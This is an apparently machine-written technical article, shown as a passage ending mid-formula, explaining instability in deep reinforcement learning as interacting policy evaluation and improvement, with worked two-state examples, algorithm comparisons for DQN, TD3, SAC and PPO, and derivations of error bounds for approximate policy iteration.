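# Analysing instability in deep reinforcement learning as a loop of policy evaluation and policy improvement

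## Policy iteration and how deep reinforcement learning carries it out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. Over many steps it learns a rule of behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks store what the agent has learned. Such agents have learned to play Atari video games and control simulated robots, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level.

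Most of these agents learn by alternating between policy evaluation and policy improvement. Evaluation estimates how much future reward the agent's policy, its current rule for choosing actions, will bring. Improvement then changes the policy to favour the actions with higher estimates. This scheme is called generalized policy iteration, and one evaluation followed by one improvement is called a round.

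With exact value estimates, each round of evaluation and improvement leaves the policy at least as good as before. Neural networks give only approximate estimates, so errors in each operation affect the other. A wrong estimate leads to a worse policy, and changing the policy makes the old estimates out of date. Training can then diverge, cycle, collapse or stop at a poor policy. A falling learning curve alone rarely shows which operation went wrong, which is why it helps to analyse an unstable algorithm as a loop of two parts.

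### States, rewards and value functions

The standard model of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r$ for each step. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

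A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

A policy $\pi$ has two value functions. The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when an agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, describes as the benefit of taking $a$ and then switching to $\pi$, relative to following $\pi$ throughout. The advantage averages to zero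 over actions drawn from $\pi$.

The value of a state and the values of its successors must agree with each other. The Bellman equation expresses this:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r + \gamma V_\pi(s') \,\right]$$

An evaluation method can start from any guess for $V$, compute the right-hand side in every state, and use the result as the next guess. This computation is called a backup. With repeated backups, the guess converges to $V_\pi$, because each backup multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

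### Exact policy iteration on two states

Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard developed policy iteration in the 1950s and 1960. It evaluates a policy exactly, replaces it with the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action in each state, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

A problem with two states, A and B, illustrates policy iteration. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other state. Staying in A gives a reward of 1, and moving out of A gives 0. In B both actions give a reward of 2. The discount factor is 0.9. Under the initial policy, the agent stays in A and moves out of B.

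| Round | Policy in A | Policy in B | V(A) | V(B) | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, move) | Q(B, stay) | Q(B, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | move | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11 |
| 2 | stay | stay | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | move | stay | 18 | 20 | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 18.2 |

In round 1, an agent in A stays there and collects a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10. An agent in B collects 2 and then goes to A, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Staying in B once before resuming the old policy would be worth 2 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.9, so the greedy policy now stays in B. Leaving A still looks slightly worse than staying, because it is worth 9.9 rather than 10.

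After the change in B, evaluation gives B the value 20, and moving out of A becomes better, at 18 against 10. Round 3 changes nothing, and the policy is optimal. The method needs several rounds because the better action in A could be identified only after the policy in B had improved and been evaluated again.

The improvement in B also turned out larger than the numbers of round 1 suggested. The estimate of 11.9 assumed one stay in B and then a return to the old policy, whereas the new policy stays every time and earns 20. The general proof that an improvement step cannot make a policy worse rests on this observation. Let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy with respect to $Q_\pi$. In each state $V_\pi(s)$ is an average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$, and the largest of these values is at least as large as the average, so

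$$V_\pi(s) \le Q_\pi(s, \pi'(s)) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V_\pi(s') \,\right]$$

where the expectation assumes that the agent takes the new action now and follows the old policy afterwards. The same inequality holds in the next state $s'$. Substituting it there lets the agent take the new action for two steps, and the right-hand side can only grow. Substituting again and again pushes the return to the old policy ever further into the future, where discounting makes it negligible. What remains is $V_{\pi'}(s)$, hence $V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$ in every state.

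If no state's value increases, the policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions, which is true only of optimal policies. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so policy iteration eventually ends.

The proof uses the exact $Q_\pi$, and the example shows how a small evaluation error can make the policy much worse. In round 3, staying in A is worth only 0.8 less than moving. Suppose an approximate evaluation overrates staying by 0.9. The greedy step then chooses to stay in A again, and the true value of A falls from 18 to 10. The new policy loses 0.8 at every step, which adds up to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8 over the discounted future, and general error bounds capture this accumulation.

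### Generalized policy iteration

Evaluation does not have to finish before improvement begins. Value iteration performs a single backup per state in each round and takes the maximum over actions within it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right]$$

The maximum is the improvement step, and the rest of the formula performs one evaluation backup under the improved policy. In the two-state problem, starting from zero, the estimates for A and B are (1, 2) after one sweep, (1.9, 3.8) after two and (3.42, 5.42) after three. The third sweep already selects the optimal actions, although the estimates need 51 sweeps to come within 0.1 of the true values, 18 and 20. Improvement depends on the order of the action values, so it can find the optimal actions while the values are still far from accurate.

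Full policy iteration runs evaluation to convergence in every round, while value iteration does one backup per round. When a table stores a separate value for each state, any number of backups in between also works, and an algorithm can even update single states in an irregular order as long as it keeps returning to all of them. Generalized policy iteration covers this whole range of methods. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives "optimistic policy iteration" as the control-engineering name for it. He also places AlphaZero in this family, as a fairly direct form of approximate policy iteration that combines a tree search with a single network for values and policy.

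*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that generalized policy iteration with one particular improvement operator still converges with noisy evaluation if the errors are independent, normally distributed, zero on average and drawn anew in every round, with a variance that shrinks to zero. Neural networks seldom meet these conditions, because their errors carry over between rounds in the same weights, are often biased in one direction, and may not shrink. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists the assumption that convergence with tables transfers to neural networks as one of the field's common pitfalls.

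### Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning

A table needs one entry per state, which is impossible when the states are images or the joint angles of a robot. According to *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), the main reason for approximation is that the number of states may be too large or infinite. Function approximation replaces the table with a model, such as a neural network, whose parameters all states share. Training on one state then changes the predictions for others, which lets the network generalise to states that were not in its training data but can also spoil predictions that were correct.

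One way to train $V(s)$ is to wait until the episode ends and use the return the agent actually received as the target. These Monte Carlo targets are correct on average but vary a great deal. Bootstrapping instead uses the reward from one step plus the model's own estimate of the rest, $r + \gamma V(s')$. This target is available immediately and varies less, but it contains any error in $V(s')$. Multi-step targets lie in between, adding up $n$ observed rewards and a final value estimate weighted by $\gamma^n$.

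In off-policy learning, the agent learns the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. This lets the agent reuse old experience, but the training data may contain too few of the states whose values the targets depend on.

Each of these is useful alone, and the combination of all three can make evaluation diverge. The literature calls the combination the deadly triad. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate it with an example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. There are two states and one weight $w$. The model's estimate for the first state is $w$ and for the second it is $2w$. All rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ would be exactly right. The first state leads to the second. A bootstrapped update at the first state moves its estimate $w$ toward the target $\gamma \cdot 2w$, which changes the weight by

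$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. For any $\gamma$ above 0.5 this pushes $w$ away from zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ each update multiplies $w$ by 1.08, and after a hundred updates it is about 2,200 times as large as at the start. Raising the estimate of the first state toward its target also raises the target, by $2\gamma$ times as much, which is 1.8 times with these numbers.

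Updates at the second state, which mostly leads back to itself, pull $w$ toward zero. If the agent trains on states as often as its policy visits them, it updates at the second state several times for each update at the first, and $w$ converges to the correct value. If the data contain only the first state, nothing counteracts the growth. With equal numbers of both states, $w$ still diverges when $\gamma$ is large enough.

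This example involves no policy improvement, so policy evaluation can fail on its own. Training on the policy's own data does not always prevent this when the model is nonlinear. *Learning to Play* (2026) points to a case in which on-policy training also diverges.

### Four questions that describe an algorithm

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms have many parts, and it is hard to tell from their names how they evaluate and improve a policy. A reader can find the loop in any of them by asking what target evaluation trains toward, how the policy improves, whose data the algorithm uses, and how often each step runs. Four widely used algorithms show the range of answers.

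The deep Q-network, or DQN, came from Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained it on Atari games. A network with weights $\theta$ estimates $Q_\theta(s,a)$, and training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s', a')$$

Here $\theta'$ are the weights of the target network, a copy of $\theta$ that the algorithm updates only occasionally. The training data come from a replay buffer, which stores past steps, so they reflect a mixture of earlier policies. While collecting data, the agent mostly takes the greedy action and sometimes a random one.

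DQN improves its policy through the maximum in its target, without a separate policy network or an explicit improvement step. The value $\max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the greedy action in $s'$, so the target evaluates a policy that is already greedy. Updating the target network changes this policy in every state at once. DQN is therefore close to the value-iteration end of the range, and the time between two updates of the target network is roughly one round of evaluation and improvement.

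A variant, double Q-learning, makes the two operations visible again. It selects the action with the current network and evaluates that action with the delayed copy, using the target $r + \gamma Q_{\theta'}(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a'))$. This is meant to reduce the overestimation that arises because a maximum over noisy estimates favours those with positive errors. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is 0.5 on average.

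Maximising over all actions is impractical when the actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's motors. Actor-critic methods train a second network for the policy, the actor, alongside the critic that estimates values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced one such method, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient, or TD3. It trains two critics toward a common target:

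$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}\big(s', \pi_{\phi'}(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

The smaller of the two estimates counteracts overestimation. The noise $\epsilon$, drawn from a normal distribution and clipped to a narrow range, smooths the target over similar actions. The actor, with weights $\phi$, follows the slope of the first critic:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q_{\theta_1}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\; \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right]$$

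The method finds the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor's weights to shift its action that way. Training uses batches of 100 steps from a buffer that holds the agent's entire history. The critics take one gradient step per environment step, and the actor takes one for every two critic steps. The target networks also update at every second critic step, moving 0.5 per cent of the way toward the current networks each time, so they lag by roughly 400 critic steps.

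Soft actor-critic, or SAC, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in the same year, uses a stochastic policy and adds a bonus for randomness. In its common form the target is

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', a') - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a'|s')\right), \qquad a' \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot|s')$$

and the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\right]$$

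Here $\alpha$ is a temperature, no longer a step size, and it sets the weight of the bonus. If the actor could represent any distribution, the best policy under this objective would choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. Improvement in SAC therefore moves the policy toward a softened version of the greedy policy, and evaluation includes the bonus in the value estimates.

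Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains on it for several passes and then throws it away. Its critic estimates $V$. From the one-step errors $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ the algorithm computes an advantage estimate for each action in the batch,

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

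where $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the estimate relies on bootstrapping. With $\lambda = 0$ it uses one reward and the critic. With $\lambda = 1$ it uses the whole observed return and subtracts the critic's estimate as a baseline. The critic trains toward $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$, with both terms computed before the update begins. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

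The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once a good action becomes more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, or a bad one less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely, its term stops contributing to the gradient, but the policy as a whole can still move past these limits.

| | Evaluation target | Improvement | Data | Frequency |
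|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | one reward plus the target network's value of the greedy next action | hidden in the max; greedy in every state at once | replay buffer, a mixture of past policies | both steps in each gradient update; the target policy changes when the copy does |
| TD3 | one reward plus the smaller of two target critics at the target actor's action, with noise | one gradient step up the first critic | replay buffer, a mixture of past policies | two critic steps per actor step |
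| SAC | as TD3, but with an action from the current stochastic actor and a randomness bonus | one gradient step toward a softened greedy policy | replay buffer, a mixture of past policies | usually one critic step per actor step |
| PPO | several observed rewards plus the critic's own values, mixed by λ | several passes of clipped gradient steps on advantages | a fresh batch from the policy at the start of the round | both steps over the same batch, then new data |

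The answers indicate where an algorithm is vulnerable. DQN, TD3 and SAC combine all three parts of the deadly triad. PPO keeps its data close to the current policy, so its evaluation is less exposed to off-policy error. However, its policy can change substantially during the passes over one batch while the advantage estimates stay fixed. TD3 and SAC update the actor using the gradient of the critic's value estimate with respect to the action, so errors in that gradient matter as much as errors in the estimate itself.

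### The gradient-ascent description

For PPO and its relatives there is a rival account with no loop in it. Let $J(\phi)$ be the expected return of the policy with weights $\phi$ from the starting state. The policy gradient theorem gives the slope of this quantity:

$$\nabla J(\phi) \propto \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a Q_\pi(s,a)\, \nabla \pi_\phi(a|s)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the state distribution, meaning how often the policy visits each state. Changing the policy also changes $\mu$, and the theorem is useful because its formula does not contain the derivative of $\mu$. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this type, estimates the slope by following the policy and weighting each action's gradient by the return that came after it. This estimate is correct on average.

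On this account, learning is noisy gradient ascent on one fixed objective. A critic only reduces the noise, since subtracting a number that does not depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged. The ascent converges to a local optimum if the steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. Instability can then come only from steps that are too large or estimates that are too noisy, so smaller steps or bigger batches should cure it.

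The two descriptions agree when the advantage estimates are correct on average, the data come from the current policy and each batch is used for one small step. Such a step both raises $J$ and shifts probability toward actions with higher values.

They differ when the critic introduces a systematic error into the gradient, as it does whenever the algorithm bootstraps from an imperfect network. The update then follows a different direction, which may not be the gradient of any fixed function. Smaller steps would move the policy along the same wrong path more slowly. Under the loop description, we should expect more accurate evaluation to help where smaller policy steps alone do not, or slower policy updates to help only because they give evaluation time to catch up.

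An experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues supports the loop description for off-policy actor-critic methods. They trained critics on a simulated hopping robot, with and without slow target networks. While the policy stayed fixed, all versions ended with similar value estimates, though the one without a target network was more volatile. Once the policy learned from the critic, fast-changing targets led to strong divergence. The researchers attribute the failure to the interplay of the two updates, in which a poor policy makes the values diverge through overestimation and inaccurate values make the policy poor. The critic was noisy in both conditions, so noise alone did not cause the divergence.

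In some problems, the gradient account also gives the better prediction. One example is a corridor of three states, with the goal beyond the right end and a reward of −1 per step. In the middle state the effects of the left and right actions are swapped, and the model represents all three states identically. An agent that chooses right with probability $p$ everywhere has an expected return from the left end of $-(4-2p)/(p(1-p))$. The best choice is $p \approx 0.59$, with a return of about −11.7. An agent that acts greedily on its action values, except for random actions in a tenth of all steps, can choose only $p = 0.95$ or $p = 0.05$, with returns of about −44 and −82. Gradient ascent on $p$ finds the best mixture, which greedy improvement cannot represent however accurate the values are. The guarantee of the improvement theorem assumes that the policy can change in each state separately,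 which shared parameters prevent.

DQN's updates cannot be explained as following the gradient of a fixed objective, because the target depends on the network's own weights, the update ignores that dependence, and the target changes during training. *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with supervised learning, where the loss function is stable and easy to optimise.

### The failures to diagnose

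A record of a training run needs at least two curves, one for the return the agent obtains and one for the values its critic predicts. Different failures produce different patterns in these two curves.

Unbounded divergence means the value estimates grow without limit until the computer can no longer represent them, as the weight $w$ does in the example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. It is rare in practice. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, and never observed it.

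They use "soft divergence" to mean that estimates exceed the largest possible value in the problem but do not grow forever. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ in magnitude, so any estimate beyond 100 must be wrong. Their estimates frequently rose above a million and typically fell back below 100 later. When the model in the Tsitsiklis–Van Roy example is given a second learnable parameter, its values also shoot up at first and then converge to zero. Attainable values in most games are far smaller than 100, so estimates can be badly wrong without soft divergence.

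Policy oscillation means that the policy keeps cycling among several alternatives. Bertsekas describes it, along with a related effect called chattering, as a known difficulty of policy iteration with approximate values. It can occur in the two-state problem. Suppose the critic is accurate for actions that the current policy takes but overestimates all others by 1 because it lacks data on them. When the policy moves out of A, the critic values staying at 18.2 and moving at 18, so the greedy step switches to staying. When the policy stays in A, the critic correctly values staying at 10 but values moving at 19 instead of the true 18, so the greedy step switches back. The true value of A alternates between 18 and 10 forever, although no estimate is off by more than 1.

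Greedy improvement makes such cycles more likely because a small change in the estimates can reverse the policy's preferred action. *Reinforcement Learning* compares how two policies respond when the estimates for two actions change from 4.90 and 5.10 to 5.05 and 4.95. Under a greedy policy with 10 per cent random actions, the probability of the first action jumps from 0.05 to 0.95. Under a policy with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the estimates, it rises from 0.45 to 0.53. *Non-Deterministic Policy Improvement Stabilizes Approximated Reinforcement Learning* (2016) links one type of instability to the greedy step in this way and reports experiments in which non-deterministic improvement kept learning stable at large discount factors.

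In a sudden collapse, the return drops within a few rounds from a level it had held for a long time and does not recover without intervention. There is no agreed threshold, so anyone counting collapses has to choose beforehand how large a drop to count and how long to wait for recovery. The lack of recovery distinguishes a collapse from the low phase of an oscillation, so an observer cannot tell them apart if the run ends too early. The value estimates may stay within their possible range throughout.

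Convergence to a poor policy is the hardest failure to notice, because both curves are smooth. The policy stops changing and is greedy with respect to the critic's values, yet a much better policy exists. In the two-state problem, suppose all estimates begin at zero and the agent starts every episode in A, never explores, and happens to stay the first time. Its estimate for staying rises to the correct value of 10, but its estimate for moving remains at 0 because it never moves. It therefore keeps collecting 10 when it could collect 18. The critic's training error is zero on all the data the agent has.

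## Calculating how errors in the two steps add up over rounds

In the two-state problem, overrating one action by 0.9 lowered the agent's return by 8. Researchers have bounded the loss that an error of a given size can cause, first for one greedy step and then for many rounds of evaluation and improvement. The bounds identify the quantities that determine whether approximate policy iteration works, but for the discount factors common in deep reinforcement learning, they are often too large to predict anything.

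### A single greedy step

Suppose an agent has an estimate $\hat V$ of the optimal state values $V_*$, and the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994 that the greedy policy for this estimate loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

compared with the optimal policy, whatever the starting state.

The proof compares the greedy action, which has the highest estimated value $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$, with the optimal one. Error in $\hat V$ can raise the greedy action's estimate by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$ and lower the optimal action's by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the greedy action is truly worse by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. Let $L$ be the policy's largest loss in any state. The agent loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ now and at most $L$ from the next state onwards, discounted by $\gamma$, so $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon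 + \gamma L$. Solving for $L$ gives the bound $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The two-state problem shows that no smaller bound holds in general. The optimal values are 18 in A and 20 in B. Suppose the estimates are 18.44 and 19.56, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.44. Staying in A and leaving it then both look worth 17.6. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it loses 8, which is also the bound the formula gives.

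When a critic estimates action values, as in DQN, its error enters the comparison of actions undiscounted. The bound is then $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is almost the same as the bound for a state-value critic when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### Repeated rounds

Over repeated rounds, $\hat V$ estimates the values of the current policy $\pi$ instead of the optimal values. Let $L$ now be the largest loss of $\pi$ compared with the optimal policy. The evaluation error $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between $\hat V$ and $V_\pi$. The improvement error $\delta$ is the largest amount by which the new policy $\pi'$ falls short of the greedy policy in any state, measured using $\hat V$.

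Some notation shortens the derivation. Let $T_\pi V$ be the value of taking one step with policy $\pi$ and then collecting $V$ in the next state, and let $TV$ be the same quantity with the best action in each state. Changing $V$ by at most $\varepsilon$ changes both by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Hence

$$T_{\pi'} V_\pi \;\ge\; T_{\pi'}\hat V - \gamma\varepsilon \;\ge\; T\hat V - \delta - \gamma\varepsilon \;\ge\; TV_\pi - (\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon)$$

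Write $e = \delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon$ for the total error in one step. Since $TV_\pi$ is at least $V_\pi$, taking one step with the new policy before returning to the old one loses at most $e$. Repeating the substitution from the exact proof lets the agent follow the new policy forever, at a cost of at most $e$ in each step:

$$V_{\pi'} \ge V_\pi - \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

A round can therefore make the policy worse, but only by this much. To compare the new policy with the optimal one, note that $TV_\pi$ is at least $V_* - \gamma L$, because the optimal first action is among the available ones. The new policy falls short of $TV_\pi$ by $e$ in its first step and by at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards, and these add up to $e/(1-\gamma)$. This gives the recursion

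$$L_{\text{next}} \le \gamma L + \frac{\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

After many rounds the influence of the first policy disappears, and the loss is at most

$$\frac{\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from summing over the steps of an episode, since the policy can repeat its mistake at every step. The other comes from summing over rounds, since each round removes only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the existing gap and adds a new error. If the policy stops changing, the second factor disappears, because setting $\pi' = \pi$ in the displayed chain gives $L \le \gamma L + e$, so the loss is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

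The following table gives the bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$.

| γ | Largest possible value | Bound if the policy stops changing | Bound if it keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.98 | 198 |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the general bound is 198, but no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound gives no information. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require $\varepsilon$ below about 0.00005, which is one two-millionth of the range of values.

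The general bound is nevertheless tight, because some problems come arbitrarily close to it. Consider a corridor with states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state 1 the agent stays forever with reward 0. In every other state $i$ it can move to state $i-1$ with reward 0, or stay with reward $-2\varepsilon(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{i-1})$. The optimal policy always moves. Errors of size $\varepsilon$ are just enough to make staying in state 2 look as good as moving, so the next policy may stay there. This lowers the true value of state 2, which makes moving into it from state 3 less attractive. In the following round, errors of the same size make staying in state 3 look as good as moving. The agent corrects its mistake in state 2 but makes a worse one in state 3, where the reward for staying is lower.

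The mistake moves one state further in each round, and the loss approaches $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 1.8, although the penalty for staying never exceeds 0.18 per step.

In most problems, the loss is smaller than the worst-case bound. In the two-state cycle described earlier, action-value errors of at most 1 produced a loss of 8, while the bound for errors of that size is 200.

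### Rounds with partial evaluation

The long-run bound has the same form when evaluation stops early. In *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration*, Scherrer, Gabillon and colleagues (2012) analysed rounds of one greedy step and $m$ evaluation backups, where $m$ ranges from 1 (value iteration) to infinity (full policy iteration). They obtained the bound $(\delta + 2\gamma\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2$ for every $m$.

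Here, the evaluation error is instead the error in fitting the result of the $m$ backups, so the fitted values may be far from the policy's true values even when this error is small. For DQN, where $m = 1$, this error is the distance between the network's values and the average of its targets.

Intermediate values of $m$ needed a new proof, because a small change in the estimates can cause a large change in the next ones. Scherrer and colleagues demonstrate this with two states that give rewards of 0 and 1 per step. The agent can move freely between them, and the greedy policy goes to the state with the higher estimate and stays there. Two sets of estimates that differ only slightly can therefore lead to different policies. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and five backups per round, the next estimates then differ by about 3.1 in both states, however small the original difference was. This jump does not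 occur with a single backup, because the agent follows the new policy for only one step before using the old estimates again.

The number of backups also matters when the greedy step uses fresh $m$-step returns and a separate model represents the policy. The bound then multiplies the value error by $\gamma^m$, because the critic estimates only the return after the first $m$ steps, but it leaves the policy model's errors at full weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, using 100 observed steps reduces the weight on the value error to 37 per cent. With a fixed number of samples, longer returns also leave fewer examples for training the policy model, so increasing $m$ reduces the effect of evaluation error but increases improvement error.

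### From worst-case to average error

All these bounds use the largest error in any state, whereas training a neural network minimises the average error over its data. Suppose one state makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and has an error of 10, while all other estimates are exact. The average error is 0.01, but it rises to 5 if the next policy spends half its time in that state. Greedy improvement makes such shifts likely because it favours actions that lead to overestimated states.

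*Approximate dynamic programming with (min, +) linear function approximation* (Chandrashekar and Bhatnagar, 2018) points out that, for models that are linear in their features, least-squares methods can guarantee a small average error when evaluating a fixed policy, but the bound for policy iteration requires a small error everywhere. Evaluation that is accurate on average therefore does not guarantee that the next policy is better.

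Concentrability coefficients bridge the gap. They measure how much more often an agent could visit a state than the training data contain it. Let $\nu$ be the state distribution of the training data and $\mu$ the distribution of states from which we want the policy to do well. For each number of steps $i$, let $c(i)$ be the smallest number such that an agent starting from $\mu$ is never more than $c(i)$ times as likely to be in a state after $i$ steps as that state is under $\nu$, whatever policies it follows on the way. The overall coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers:

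$$C = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (i+1)\,\gamma^i c(i)$$

Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, gives the general form of the resulting bounds. For root-mean-square errors, it is

$$\text{loss under } \mu \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{error under } \nu$$

in the long run. The coefficient can be enormous. If $n$ actions in a starting state lead to $n$ different states, at least one of these states makes up no more than $1/n$ of any dataset, so $c(1)$ is at least $n$. In a deterministic problem with continuous actions, such as many simulated robot tasks, an agent can reach infinitely many states in one step, and the coefficient is infinite. Randomness in the environment reduces it by spreading each action's outcomes over many states.

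The coefficient is also difficult to calculate. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, note that it depends on every state that any policy can reach, so it rarely helps a practitioner choose which data to collect. In their experiments with fixed datasets, results were better when the data both covered many states and actions and came from reasonably good policies. They also describe a 2019 result by Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang that, without some restriction on the environment, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

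### Scherrer's comparison of policy iteration schemes

The coefficient $C$ covers all possible policies because ordinary policy iteration may switch to any of them. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares ordinary policy iteration with schemes that change the agent's behaviour more gradually. In the following table, $\varepsilon$ is the average error of the greedy step under the training distribution. The table leaves out constants and gives one of several bounds for each scheme.

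| Scheme | Behaviour after each round | States the data must cover | Loss | Rounds | Stored policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate policy iteration | follows the new greedy policy | all that any policies can reach | ε/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Conservative policy iteration | mixes a small share of the new policy into the old one | those an optimal policy visits | ε/(1−γ)² | 1/ε² | one per round |
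| Policy search by dynamic programming | follows the newest policy for one step, then the one before it, and so on | those an optimal policy visits | ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | one per round |
| Non-stationary policy iteration | cycles through the last m policies | all that any policies can reach | ε/((1−γ)(1−γᵐ)) | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) | m |

The schemes differ most in the data they need. For the two schemes in the middle, the bound remains finite if the data cover the states that an optimal policy visits. Such a dataset exists for every problem, but in some problems no dataset covers all the states that policies can reach. The guarantee for conservative policy iteration can therefore be arbitrarily better than the one for the ordinary scheme.

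The conservative scheme can also require far more rounds than the ordinary one. With values up to 10, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Scherrer's formulas give upper bounds of 648,000 rounds for the conservative scheme and 47 for the ordinary one. Policy search by dynamic programming avoids the extra rounds but has to store every policy it has produced.

Cycling through several policies reduces the error that accumulates over rounds. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\varepsilon$ is 10,000 for a single policy, about 1,050 for ten policies and about 160 for a hundred, ignoring changes in the concentrability coefficient. Cycling helps in the corridor because an agent that follows only the newest policy stays in the wrong state forever, while one that cycles through the last ten makes this mistake once and then follows an older policy that moves on.

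DQN, TD3, SAC and PPO normally act with one current policy. At best, the guarantee in the first row applies to them, and only to the extent that they take a full greedy step in each round.

### Theorems for neural networks

The classical bounds take the error in each round as given. Recent work derives it from the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of training. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review a bound of this kind for a method that alternates greedy improvement with neural policy evaluation. After $J$ rounds the loss is at most

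$$\frac{2\gamma\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_j \sqrt{E^{\text{app}}_j + 2E^{\text{stat}}_j + E^{\text{opt}}_j} \;+\; \frac{2\gamma^{(J+2)/2} R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

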